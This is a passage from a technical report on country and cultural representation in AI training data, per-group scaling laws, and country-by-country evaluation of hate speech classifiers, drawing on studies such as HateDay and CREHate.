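| Aya | Instructions from a multilingual community | 134,000 | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preferences from a multilingual community | 8,010 | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Users' conversations with AI | 2,910,000 | 23.9% |

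The researchers call the drop in cultural content after pretraining a "culture funnel", although the decline isn't steady, since UltraFeedback has more cultural content than Dolci. Much of the drop comes from the choice of subjects. Mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci samples and almost none of CulturaX. If each subject in Dolci had as much cultural content as it has in CulturaX, Dolci's total would be about 35%, so the mix of subjects accounts for roughly 30 points of the 53-percentage-point gap between the two datasets.

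The remaining difference may be partly due to what the researchers tagged. They tagged the full text of web pages but only the prompts in post-training data, and a long page has more room for a cultural reference than a short question. ShareLM may be a fairer comparison because it also consists of prompts. Its users' prompts had cultural content about twice as often as Dolci's.

The country tags show large imbalances within languages. These are the most frequent countries in CulturaX, as a percentage of the cultural samples in each language that have a location tag:

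| Language | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | United States, 18.1% | India, 8.3% | United Kingdom, 4.5% |
| Spanish | Spain, 31.5% | Mexico, 13.5% | Argentina, 12.5% |
| Arabic | Egypt, 18.7% | Saudi Arabia, 10.8% | Morocco, 5.7% |
| Portuguese | Brazil, 74.1% | Portugal, 10.7% | United States, 1.3% |
| German | Germany, 63.3% | Austria, 8.8% | Switzerland, 5.8% |
| Amharic | Ethiopia, 73.4% | Turkey, 2.9% | Eritrea, 2.4% |

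Spain's share of the Spanish data here is far larger than its share of the world's Spanish speakers. Egypt has the largest share of the Arabic data, although it was underrepresented in the hate speech datasets that Tonneau and colleagues surveyed. A country's position in one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its position in another, even in the same language.

Across all languages, India was the most frequent country in both CulturaX and Dolci. For CulturaX, this may partly reflect the sampling. The researchers took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in each of the other languages, which gives extra weight to countries with many written languages. The tags also miss some text about a country, because the tagging instructions were to mark the location of purely factual questions as unknown. A question about Nigeria's population, for example, would not count toward Nigeria.

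Sahu and colleagues also added languages to each dataset one at a time. The number of distinct places kept rising, while the percentage of cultural content leveled off. Adding data can never reduce the number of distinct places, but it raises the cultural percentage only if the new text has a higher percentage of cultural content than the existing text. A mathematics exercise in Portuguese usually has no more cultural content than one in English, and translating English prompts adds a language without adding places.

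People often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Three annotators per language labeled prompts from Aya, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to the country share α), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Annotators' agreement on which type of cultural content a prompt contained, if any, ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Agreement between the tagging model and the majority of annotators ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi.

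The difference between 65% and 12% is probably too large to be a tagging error, but the difference between 12% and 18% might be one. Annotators agreed much more on whether a prompt concerned a particular place, with scores of at least 0.71 in every language except Korean. Location tags are therefore better than cultural tags for counting countries, though this check didn't test whether the model had picked the right country.

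### Where preference annotators live

In preference training, annotators compare several answers to a prompt, and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones the annotators chose. The annotators' country can matter even when the prompt doesn't mention a place, because an answer that seems polite in one country may seem evasive in another.

Developers publish little about where their annotators live. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The PRISM dataset was designed to be broader and drew on 1,500 people from 75 countries, but it is tiny compared with most training sets. UltraFeedback used an AI model instead of human annotators to judge answers, so its preferences depend on that model's training.

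### Recording the share at each step

An auditor can measure these changes by taking a random sample of pages from each country before filtering and recording which step, if any, removes each page. With 400 pages per country, the estimated fraction that remains is accurate to within about 5 percentage points. A strict filter requires a larger sample, because if only 5% of pages remain, 400 pages leave about 20 to count. The formula at the start of this section then gives the new shares from these fractions. Counting words as well as pages is useful because long pages have more weight in pretraining.

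Post-training datasets need their own counts, with separate columns for prompts and annotators. The first row below is an invented example that uses the two filters described earlier for India. Other steps, such as removing duplicates, can have their own columns.

| Country | Collected pages | After language identification | After quality filter | Instruction prompts | Preference prompts | Preference annotators |
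|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India (example) | 8.0% | 7.6% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Country A | | | | | | |
| Country B | | | | | | |
| Other known countries | | | | | | |
| Unknown, as a share of all samples | | | | | | |

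## Predicting error from sample counts

A team that has counted its samples can try to predict how many errors a model will make for each country, and how much more data would help. The average error across users is

E = γ₁E₁ + γ₂E₂ + … + γₖEₖ

where E₁ is the error for country 1 and γ₁ is that country's fraction of the reference population. The training loss has the same form, but its weights are the country shares α. Since α does not appear in the formula for users' average error, changing the shares in the training data affects that average only by changing the errors for individual countries. The task is therefore to predict each country's error from the number of samples from that country and from everywhere else. (The formula works for error rates and other averages over single texts. It fails for measures that compare texts with one another, such as how often a model ranks a hateful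 post above a harmless one.)

### A scaling law for each group

Error usually falls quickly with the first samples and more slowly after that. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) described this for separate groups of people, using a curve that falls toward a constant as a group's samples increase. They divided each group's error into variance, bias and noise. Variance comes from training on one random sample instead of another, and more data reduces it. Bias is the gap between the model's typical prediction and the best possible one, and it can remain even with more data when the type of model doesn't suit the group. Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction makes, because the input doesn't fully determine the answer.

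Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added a term for the data from all groups together:

E_g ≈ σ_g²·n_g^(−p) + τ_g²·n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of samples from group g and n is the total number. Researchers estimate the other values by training many models on subsets of different sizes.

The first term covers what a model can learn only from the group's own samples. For a country, this could be local insults, slang and the names of politicians. The second covers what it can learn from any group's samples, such as grammar or the usual wording of a threat. The constant δ is the error that no amount of data removes, which in Chen and colleagues' terminology is the noise plus any remaining bias.

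Noise can differ a lot between countries. For *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 3,200 YouTube comments each from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three local annotators labeled every comment under the same guidelines, marking whether it referred to gender and, if so, whether negatively, positively or neutrally. Agreement on the final label, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 in India and 0.47 in Nigeria. Nigerian annotators often disagreed about short phrases such as "man must hustle", which can be read as a description, praise or a stereotype. A classifier tested on these labels would probably have a higher δ for Nigeria than for India, however many Nigerian comments it was trained on.

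The law has two simple extremes. If a team trains a separate classifier for each country, other countries' samples have no effect and τ is 0. If country makes no difference to the task and the model reflects this, σ is 0. Rolf and colleagues also worked out a case in between, a linear model in which two groups share every coefficient but start from different baselines. Its squared error is approximately

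s²(1 + 1/n_g + d/n)

where s² is the random noise and d is the number of features. The 1/n_g comes from estimating the group's own baseline, for which only its own samples help. The d/n comes from estimating the shared coefficients, for which all samples help.

### A worked example

If p = 0.5, the first term is inversely proportional to the square root of the country's sample count. With σ² = 1, a country with 10,000 samples has a first term of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point of error. A country with 100 samples has a first term of 1/√100 = 0.10, or 10 points.

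To complete the example, let τ² = 2, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.03 for both countries, and let 80% of users live in A and 20% in B.

| Training data | Samples from A | Samples from B | Error in A | Error in B | Average error for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 100 | 6.0% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| 300 more from A | 10,300 | 100 | 5.9% | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| 10,000 more from A | 20,000 | 100 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 7.0% |
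| 300 more from B | 10,000 | 400 | 6.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% |

Adding 300 samples from B lowers the average error more than adding 10,000 from A, even though A has four times as many users. B has few samples, so its error has more room to fall, and this outweighs its smaller γ. The same reasoning leads to a formula for the best country shares, but the shares it gives depend heavily on p and σ, which a team has to estimate.

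### Fits to real data

Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets, allowing p and q to differ between groups. Only one dataset consists of text. It contains reviews from the book site Goodreads, from which a simple classifier predicts the reader's rating on a scale of 1 to 5. The two groups are reviews of history books and reviews of fantasy books, not countries. The researchers trained models on 124 combinations of group sizes, ten times each, and measured how far the predicted ratings were from the real ones.

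| Genre | σ | p | τ | q | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.16 | 0.074 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Fantasy | 0.62 (± 0.69) | 0.020 | 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.00 (± 0.72) |

In these fits, total data mattered much more than data from the same genre. Going from 5,000 reviews to 50,000, half from each genre, would lower the second term by about 0.15 rating points for history and 0.21 for fantasy, but the first term by only 0.002 and 0.015. With p = 0.074, a hundredfold difference in a group's own samples changes the first term by a factor of 1.4, compared with 10 in the worked example.

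A country's own data may matter more than this fit suggests. Praise for a history book probably resembles praise for a fantasy novel more than Nigerian insults resemble British ones. The fit also covers only models trained on at least 2,500 reviews from the genre, so it can't be used to estimate how much the first hundred samples help. In another of the datasets, which contains photos of animals and vehicles, the values of p were 0.47 and 0.54, and the other group's photos had almost no effect.

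The fitted values were also unstable. The ± figures in the table are standard deviations, and for fantasy they are larger than the estimates. This is because, with p = 0.020, the first term for fantasy is about 0.31 at 25,000 reviews and barely falls with more data, so it behaves almost like a constant. A smaller σ and a larger δ would fit the same errors about as well. The two fits differ on whether more fantasy reviews would reduce error very slowly or not at all.

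Chen and colleagues warned that δ is hard to estimate because the falling part of the curve dominates at practical sample sizes. Rolf and colleagues found that the estimates also changed with the smallest group size they included and with the choice of subsets. In a dataset on students in online courses, leaving out demographic inputs raised p for the less educated group from 0.14 to 1.0.

This instability affects practical decisions. In one experiment, the researchers fitted the law to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews per genre, then calculated which mix would give the lowest error for the worse-off genre in a new dataset of 40,000 reviews. Across ten different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%. For a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, the same size as the pilot, it ranged only from 0.02% to 4%. The law is therefore much safer for predicting the effect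 of a modest addition than for planning a dataset many times larger than the pilot.

### Data from other groups

The second term assumes that all samples are equally useful, so that a British post helps a model with Ghanaian posts as much as a Nigerian one does. It also assumes that more data never hurts. Neither assumption always holds. When Rolf and colleagues removed the largest study from a collection of skin images, the model became slightly better at telling benign from malignant lesions in the remaining studies. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) reports a similar result for intensive care records. It started with 1,000 samples from a hospital and added 1,000 more from one source at a time. The additions did not reliably improve results for patient subgroups, even when they came from the same hospital, and the amount of subgroup data in the added source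 poorly predicted the effect.

A more detailed law can give each source its own weight. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) did this for languages, using 774 training runs. Its law replaces the sample count with an "effective" amount of data, which is the sum of the target language's own text, the text in three other languages multiplied by a separate weight for each, and all remaining text multiplied by one common weight. It also discounts text that the model has already seen. Predictions for language mixtures not used to fit the law scored 0.66 (where 1 is perfect) with a single weight for all other languages, and 0.82 with separate weights for three of them.

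Longpre and colleagues also found that languages often interfere with each other. On average, models trained on two languages in equal parts needed more than twice as much training as a single-language model to reach the same loss, though the excess was smaller for languages with the same script. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Data from countries that share a language probably interferes less, since most of the vocabulary is the same, but there is no comparable table of weights for countries.

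Data from other groups can be enough to train a hate speech classifier. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) tested classifiers on a language they had not been fine-tuned on. For Persian, training on Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian together gave an F1 score of 83 out of 100 (F1 combines missed and false detections), compared with 80 for a baseline with a single source. Including Persian in the training data gave about the same gain.

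Koch and colleagues' results on comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria suggest the opposite. For each country, they compared classifiers trained on its own comments, on all three countries' comments, and on only the other two countries' comments. The first two types scored within two points of each other, while the third did far worse. In terms of the law, the country's own comments mattered a great deal and the others added little. The researchers attribute the drop to cultural differences, not to the size of the training sets. Language is another possible cause. The Indian comments include Hindi, the Kenyan ones Swahili, and the Nigerian ones Yoruba and Hausa, so leaving out a country also leaves out most of the text in its languages.

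### When a group's share matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict whether a group's share matters without first training dozens of models. They used four datasets: colored handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images, and online comments labeled as toxic or not. They took a model already trained on part of a dataset and fine-tuned it on 11 mixes, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They kept the total number of samples the same, so only the first term in Rolf and colleagues' law would change.

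The researchers also tried to fit that law, but the estimates were again unstable, particularly for groups whose error hardly changed with their share, so they fitted straight lines instead. The slope is the change in a group's accuracy as its share goes from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups. Slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, so fine-tuning on a group's samples made no difference to its accuracy in some cases and raised it by up to 14 percentage points in others.

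The comments were grouped by year and by whether they mention an identity, not by country. These are the slopes in percentage points:

| Groups of comments | Whole model fine-tuned | Only the last layer fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mention sexual orientation or not | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Mention race or not | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Mention religion or not | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mention gender or not | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Before or after 2017 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
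| Random halves | 0.8 | −0.1 |

A straight line probably understates the value of the first samples. Across the datasets, the effect on the loss was about twice as steep when a group had under 10% or over 90% of the data. In an uneven dataset, most countries have under 10%.

Alloula and colleagues explain the differences with the latent separation hypothesis, according to which a group's share of the data matters more the further apart the two groups' internal representations are. An internal representation is the long list of numbers a classifier converts each text or image into before making its decision. In the digit experiment, the model had to tell odd numbers from even ones, so it needed to recognize the digit but could ignore its color. Its representations separated digits below 5 from the rest more than red digits from green ones. Accuracy on the low digits dropped sharply when they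 were missing from the fine-tuning data, while accuracy on green digits stayed about the same without any green examples. Similarly, a country's share may matter little if its posts differ from another country's only in place names, and more if they use different insults.

The hypothesis has a fair amount of support. The correlation between separation and sensitivity was positive in all three real datasets, though it ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model or trained it from scratch. For two general-purpose X-ray models, they correctly predicted that balancing the data by X-ray angle would help more than balancing it by gender or race.

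The evidence for text is weaker than these results suggest. Across all datasets, a group's share of the earlier training data, the model's initial accuracy on the group, and the group's mix of labels did not consistently predict sensitivity. In the comments, however, initial accuracy and label mix both correlated strongly with sensitivity (0.93 and −0.95). About 26% of comments mentioning race or sexual orientation were toxic, compared with roughly 10% of those that didn't, so separation may not explain these groups' sensitivity.

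The researchers also trained an X-ray model to keep the groups' representations closer together. The average slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79% to 74%. This is limited evidence of a causal link, since the slope was already small and accuracy dropped.

### The theorem and its limits

Alloula and colleagues proved one part of the hypothesis. Take a model whose representations are fixed, and train two final classifiers on top of it, using data that differs only in the groups' shares. Suppose that, among texts with the same label, the two groups' representations differ by at most ε. The measure is total variation distance, which is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Then

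|change in a group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

If ε is 0.05 and the two classifiers' overall accuracy differs by 1 percentage point, no group's accuracy can differ by more than 11 points. Changing the groups' shares of the training data can therefore do little for either group if their representations are nearly identical. The converse doesn't hold, because groups with very different representations can also do equally well with any mix.

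The proof covers two-label tasks in which both labels count equally toward accuracy. It doesn't cover training that changes the representations, which is how most developers fine-tune a classifier and where the slopes were largest. The limit is also loose. For most groups outside the skin images, the limit was below 25 points, while the measured slopes with fixed representations were at most about 2 points.

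The researchers estimated ε by comparing the groups on each number in the representation separately and averaging the results. Two groups can match on every number and still differ in how the numbers combine, so this estimate can be too low. Small samples raise the estimate, because chance differences make groups look further apart than they are. A team that applies this method to countries should compare each result with random groups of the same size. Otherwise, the countries with the fewest samples will tend to look the most distinctive.

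### When two countries label the same text differently

More data can't resolve a disagreement about the right answer. Suppose countries A and B produce the same kinds of posts, but their annotators label 20% of them differently, close to the average disagreement in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. For simplicity, assume people in A consider all of these contested posts hateful and people in B consider them harmless. A shared classifier is given the text but not the country, and 95% of its training data comes from A.

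With 10,000 training posts, 1,900 contested posts are labeled hateful and 100 are labeled harmless, so the classifier learns to call them hateful. Even if it gets everything else right, its error rate is 0% in A and 20% in B. With 10 million posts, the counts are 1.9 million and 100,000, so the ratio is still 19 to 1 and the error rate in B is still 20%.

If B's share of the contested posts rises above half, the classifier learns to call them harmless, and the 20% error moves from B to A. A classifier that gives each text a single answer must be wrong about each contested post for one of the two countries, so the two error rates add up to at least 20%. The higher of the two rates can't fall below 10%, and reaching 10% requires following A on half of the contested posts and B on the other half. Real classifiers would shift more gradually as the shares change, because some contested words are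 more common in one country's posts than in the other's.

The law misses this because its fixed δ makes the error left after unlimited data the same for all country shares. In the example, the remaining error in B is 20% when B has 5% or 40% of the data, and 0% when it has 60%. A team that fitted the law to experiments with shares of 5% to 40% would estimate δ at 20% for B and conclude that more data from B could never help. The law also cannot describe the jump in A's error from 0% to 20% as B's data grows, because both of the law's data terms can only fall.

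Telling the classifier which country each post is from removes the conflict. It can then learn both answers, and its error in B can fall toward zero as B's samples increase. But it can learn B's answers only from B's samples, and the original 10,000 posts include just 100 contested ones from B. In two datasets about people's income and course results, Rolf and colleagues found that errors for groups with very small shares tended to rise more steeply when the model had group information as an input, probably because it had so few examples to learn from. The classifier also needs to be given the country when it is in use, and the country of many posts is unknown. The GPT-4 test in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* suggested that naming a country can't replace local samples, since specifying Singapore in the question slightly lowered the match with Singapore's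 labels, from 74.7% to 73.3%.

The distance between representations can reveal such a conflict, but only if the labels come from both countries. In the example, the posts are identical, so a comparison that ignores labels would give a distance of zero. Suppose annotators in A label half of all posts hateful, including the contested 20%, and annotators in B label only the other 30% hateful. Contested posts then make up 40% of the hateful posts in A and none of those in B, so the distance is at least 0.4. If annotators in A had labeled the posts from both countries, this distance would also be zero. A test using those labels would show no errors in B, although people there would disagree with the classifier about one post in five.

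## Testing a classifier country by country

The scaling laws in the previous section are too unstable to show how well a classifier works in a particular country, so a team also has to test the classifier there. Results from different countries are comparable only if the tests are otherwise the same.

### Designing the test

The test posts for each country should be a random sample of the posts that the classifier will handle there. Searching for slurs finds hateful posts with less effort, but it misses hate that uses other words. It also leaves out most of the ordinary posts that a classifier could flag by mistake.

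Several people from the country should label every post, using the same guidelines in all countries. Replacing them with a language model is risky. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a model's labels differed from human labels by more than 5% in six of ten languages, though the labels were for AI systems' answers, not social media posts.

The team must also use the same classifier and the same threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a post, in every country. The team can then calculate the recall (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags) and the false positive rate (the share of other posts that it flags).

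Each result needs a confidence interval, because recall measured on a small sample can be far from the true value by chance. If a country's sample contains 40 hateful posts and the classifier catches 32, the measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 90%. A gap of up to about 18 percentage points between this country and another with 40 hateful posts could easily be chance. In a test of many countries, chance alone may explain which one has the highest measured error.

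Getting more hateful posts is expensive because they are rare:

| Hateful posts in the sample | 95% interval if measured recall is 80% | Random posts needed if 1.7% are hateful | Random posts needed if 0.2% are hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 65–90% | 2,400 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 71–87% | 5,900 | 50,000 |
| 400 | 76–84% | 23,500 | 200,000 |

The false positive rate is much easier to measure. In a sample of 20,000 posts, almost all of them not hateful, a measured rate of 2% is accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

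A team can label fewer posts by sampling high-scoring ones more heavily. If annotators label every post with a score in the top 5% and one in ten of the others, each hateful post they find among the others counts as ten. The confidence interval has to account for these weights, since a few hateful posts in the lower-scoring group can change the estimated recall a lot.

### Four countries in HateDay

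Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) followed most of this procedure in *HATEDAY*. They started with all 375 million tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022 and drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, 240,000 in total. They geocoded profile locations to find users' countries.

Three annotators labeled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and each tweet got the majority label. The annotators had first practiced on older datasets until their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, reached 0.7. The annotators for India, Kenya and Nigeria were all citizens of those countries. Two of the three for the United States were American, and the third was a German who had lived there for more than five years.

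The researchers compared classifiers by average precision. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and average precision summarizes it over all possible thresholds for flagging a post. Average precision is 100% if every hateful post scores higher than every non-hateful post. If the scores are random, it roughly equals the prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful.

The best classifier for each country had an average precision of 42.9% in India, 30.9% in Nigeria, 12.3% in the United States and 9.1% in Kenya. The United States scored lower than India and Nigeria even though most English hate speech datasets come from there, so the amount of data from a country did not determine performance.

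Nigeria's result isn't directly comparable with the others, because it comes from a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets. The best results for the other three countries come from Perspective API, which scored only 8.6% on the Nigerian tweets. Local training data probably helped, but the Nigerian classifier also had an advantage because HateDay's guidelines drew on the definition and instructions used to label its training data. The classifier's confidence interval of ±1.3 points also looks too narrow for a sample with roughly 60 hateful tweets. Perspective API's interval on the same tweets is ±6.5 points.

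Tonneau and colleagues think the datasets often cover the wrong targets of hate. Political hate is among the most common kinds in the US tweets but less common in the datasets. In India, 41% of the hateful tweets were about religion, mostly attacks on Muslims, and Indian datasets cover religious hate well. Across the eight languages and four countries, average precision correlated strongly with how well the targets in the datasets matched those in real tweets (0.76), but not significantly with the number of labeled samples (−0.47).

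This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. There are only 12 data points, and the tweets were compared with academic datasets, which may differ from the data behind Perspective API. The simple correlation also doesn't account for differences in prevalence.

The classifier also gave high scores to tweets that were offensive but not hateful, such as "Stop spewing rubbish, fool." On average, these made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In the US and Kenya, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking.

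Perspective API's average precision for India and the US differed by about 31 points on HateDay's random tweets, but by less than 10 points on existing datasets. Testing only on the existing datasets would have missed most of the gap.

### How prevalence alone creates a gap

Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate in both India and Kenya. In India, where 1.7% of HateDay's tweets were hateful, 10,000 tweets include 170 hateful ones. The classifier catches 136 of these and wrongly flags 197 others, so its precision is 136/333, or 41%. In Kenya, where 0.2% were hateful, it catches 16 of the 20 hateful tweets in 10,000 and wrongly flags 200 others, so its precision is 16/216, or 7%.

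In general, if π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this formula to all four countries and compares the results with Perspective API's measured average precision.

| Country | Hateful tweets | Precision with 80% recall and 2% false positives | Perspective API's average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 41% | 42.9% ± 5.8 |
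| United States | 0.5% | 17% | 12.3% ± 3.4 |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 11% | 8.6% ± 6.5 |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 7% | 9.1% ± 6.1 |

The close match is partly luck, since average precision covers many thresholds and the example uses only one. But the example shows that differences in prevalence alone could produce most of the measured gap. The HateDay scores are therefore weak evidence that Perspective API is better at recognizing hate in India than in the United States.

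Low precision is still a problem for Kenyan users, because more than nine in ten of the tweets flagged in the example are not hateful. But it doesn't show that the classifier handles Kenyan English badly, and more Kenyan training data might not fix it.

Recall, the false positive rate and the area under the ROC curve don't depend on prevalence. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random hateful post scores higher than a random post that isn't hateful. Precision, average precision, F1 and accuracy do depend on prevalence. For example, a classifier that never flags anything would be 99.8% accurate in Kenya and 98.3% accurate in India. To compare precision across countries, a team can use the formula to recalculate it with the same prevalence for every country.

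These measures can still differ between countries for reasons unrelated to how well a classifier handles local language. For example, a country with many insults that aren't hateful will probably have a higher false positive rate. In HateDay, offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese. Separate false positive rates for offensive and neutral posts would show the effect of such differences.

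Prevalence also depends on the definition of hate. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the samples to 45,000 tweets per language or country and used Twitter's own policy, which protects groups defined by race and religion, among others, but not political groups. The first author also checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful, which makes the labels more consistent between countries but gives local annotators less influence. In the Indian sample, 294 of the 45,000 tweets were labeled hateful, or about 0.65%, compared with 1.7% of HateDay's 20,000.

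The 2026 study also tested GPT-5.1, which reached high recall only with very low precision, partly because hate is so rare. At the study's average prevalence of 0.29%, a classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate would have a precision of only about 12%. The main results are by language rather than by country, because the researchers could identify a country for only about a quarter of users.

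### The same posts labeled in five countries

HateDay's annotators labeled different tweets in each country, so the test can't show whether they would have disagreed about the same tweet. The CREHate dataset, from *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, was designed to compare how people in different countries label the same posts. Of its 1,580 posts, 980 come from an older dataset with mostly North American content. The researchers found the other 600 by searching Reddit and YouTube for terms that people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa had suggested. Five people from each of these countries and five from the United States labeled every post, and the majority in each country decided that country's label for the post.

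All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and the UK agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%). The researchers examined 400 of the disputed posts and most often attributed the disagreement to sarcasm, followed by personal views on divisive topics.

Much of this disagreement has little to do with country. When the researchers formed random panels of five from all the annotators, two panels agreed on about 81% of posts, only slightly more than the 78.8% average for two countries. The gap between Singapore and South Africa is too large to be chance, but the researchers recruited annotators in those countries through different crowdsourcing companies, which may have contributed.

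GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the US labels and 74.7% of Singapore's. On posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed, the figures rose to 95.3% and 87.1%, but the gap remained. Uncertain labels therefore don't seem to be its main cause, though the two countries' annotators were unanimous on different posts. Other models had different patterns. Flan-T5 matched the US labels least often, although its results for the five countries were within about a point of each other.

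GPT-4's agreement with a country's labels also varied with the origin of the posts. It matched 80.6% of South Africa's labels on the older, mostly North American posts, but 73.8% on the newly collected ones. The new posts more often required local knowledge, such as what the EFF is (a South African political party). Comparing posts from several places using one country's labels reveals such differences. But CREHate doesn't measure how many mistakes people in each country encounter, because its makers selected posts that were likely to be hateful.

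### Different cities in one country

*Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Lwowski, Rad and Rios, 2022) compared 15 US cities instead of countries. Its dataset, GeoOLID, has 14,090 tweets from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, with 906 to 1,002 from each city. Most came from searches for insults and for words such as "Wuhan". Students labeled the tweets and the researchers then revised the labels, so the test doesn't measure disagreement between cities about what is offensive.

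Five types of classifier were trained on OLID, an older dataset of 14,100 tweets. The average F1 ranged from 0.588 in Houston to 0.715 in Detroit, and the false positive rate from 9.3% in Miami to 16.7% in Phoenix. With the number of tweets tested per city, the test could reliably detect accuracy differences of about 5 points or more, so it can't rank cities with similar results.

Detroit's F1 was 0.13 higher than Houston's, and the difference in their shares of offensive tweets explains only a small part of that gap. About 40% of Detroit's tweets were offensive and 32% of Houston's, which would give Detroit a higher F1 even if the classifiers worked equally well in both cities. But if Houston had Detroit's share of offensive tweets, its F1 would rise by only about 0.03. The average F1 and false positive rates imply that recall also differed, at roughly 69% in Detroit and 55% in Houston.

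The tweets' topics were a more likely cause of some misses. The researchers read up to 100 missed tweets from each city and found many racist ones in El Paso, Phoenix, San Antonio and Houston, including some that described migrants as a "horde". Tweets about the border were also more common in states near Mexico. In New Orleans, Philadelphia and Memphis, the classifiers often missed unusual spellings of swear words.

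The classifiers wrongly flagged 15.4% of inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9.2% of those in standard American English. But a city's false positive rate had almost no correlation with its share of Black residents. Lwowski and colleagues suggest that most Black residents don't always write in African American English and that the tweets' topics had a larger effect. For the same reason, a classifier with a high error rate on Nigerian Pidgin may not have an equally high error rate across all posts from Nigeria.

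### Sentiment, sarcasm and stereotypes

In *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on Australian, Indian and British English. The models had to judge whether Google reviews and Reddit comments were positive or negative, and whether the Reddit comments were sarcastic. The researchers fine-tuned each model on text from one country and tested it on other text from the same country. Each score below is the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels, averaged over the nine models.

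| Country | Google reviews for training | Sentiment score, Google | Reddit comments for training | Sentiment score, Reddit | Sarcasm score | Sarcastic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 946 | 0.94 | 1,763 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 42% |
| India | 1,648 | 0.64 | 1,686 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 1,817 | 0.86 | 1,007 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 22% |

Australia had the fewest Google reviews for fine-tuning and the highest score, while India had far more reviews and a much lower score, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The share of positive reviews doesn't explain it either, since it was about three quarters in each country. The sarcasm scores are harder to compare because sarcasm was three times as common in the Australian comments as in the Indian ones.

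Only one person per country labeled the texts, but when someone else relabeled 50 of them, agreement on sentiment was about the same for India as for Australia. Unreliable labels therefore probably don't explain India's lower score.

Dialect is a possible cause. The researchers found 97 features of Indian English in 90 texts that one model, Mistral, misclassified, and only 9 features of Australian English in 70 misclassified Australian texts. But they didn't count such features in the texts that Mistral classified correctly. If those texts had just as many, dialect wouldn't explain the errors.

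The order of countries can also change with the task. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026) tested seven models on slang, and they selected the right word 54% of the time for Indian English and 44% for Australian English. A result from one task is not enough to justify calling a model "worse at Indian English".

In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a statement expressed a stereotype that people recognize in the United States, the Netherlands or China. Each of the 728 statements contains a stereotype, but people in a given country may not recognize it. The models said "yes" far too often. With English instructions, GPT-5.2 correctly identified only 13% of the statements that people in the US don't recognize as stereotypes. Newer models may be more selective.

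Scores were higher for China than for the other two countries, but Spliethöver and colleagues attribute this to more of the statements being recognized stereotypes in China. A model that usually outputs "yes" is therefore right more often there.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama on general instructions in Dutch. Its F1 for the Netherlands was 0.371 before fine-tuning, 0.355 after 10,000 examples, 0.391 after 200,000 and 0.381 after 400,000. The data had nothing to do with stereotypes, so it is unsurprising that it helped little.

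### Finding the cause of a gap

Suppose a classifier does worse in country B than in country A, and the confidence intervals show that the gap probably isn't chance. Different causes require different fixes, and a team can test for each of them:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that suggests this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different prevalence | Compare recall and false positive rates, or recalculate precision with the same prevalence | The gap mostly disappears |
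| Label conflict | Have people in A and B label the same posts, with two panels in each country | Panels from different countries disagree more than panels from the same country, and many errors are on the disputed posts |
| Topic mismatch | Compare errors separately for each topic or target of hate | The gap is much smaller within topics, and the training data has few posts on the topics with high error |
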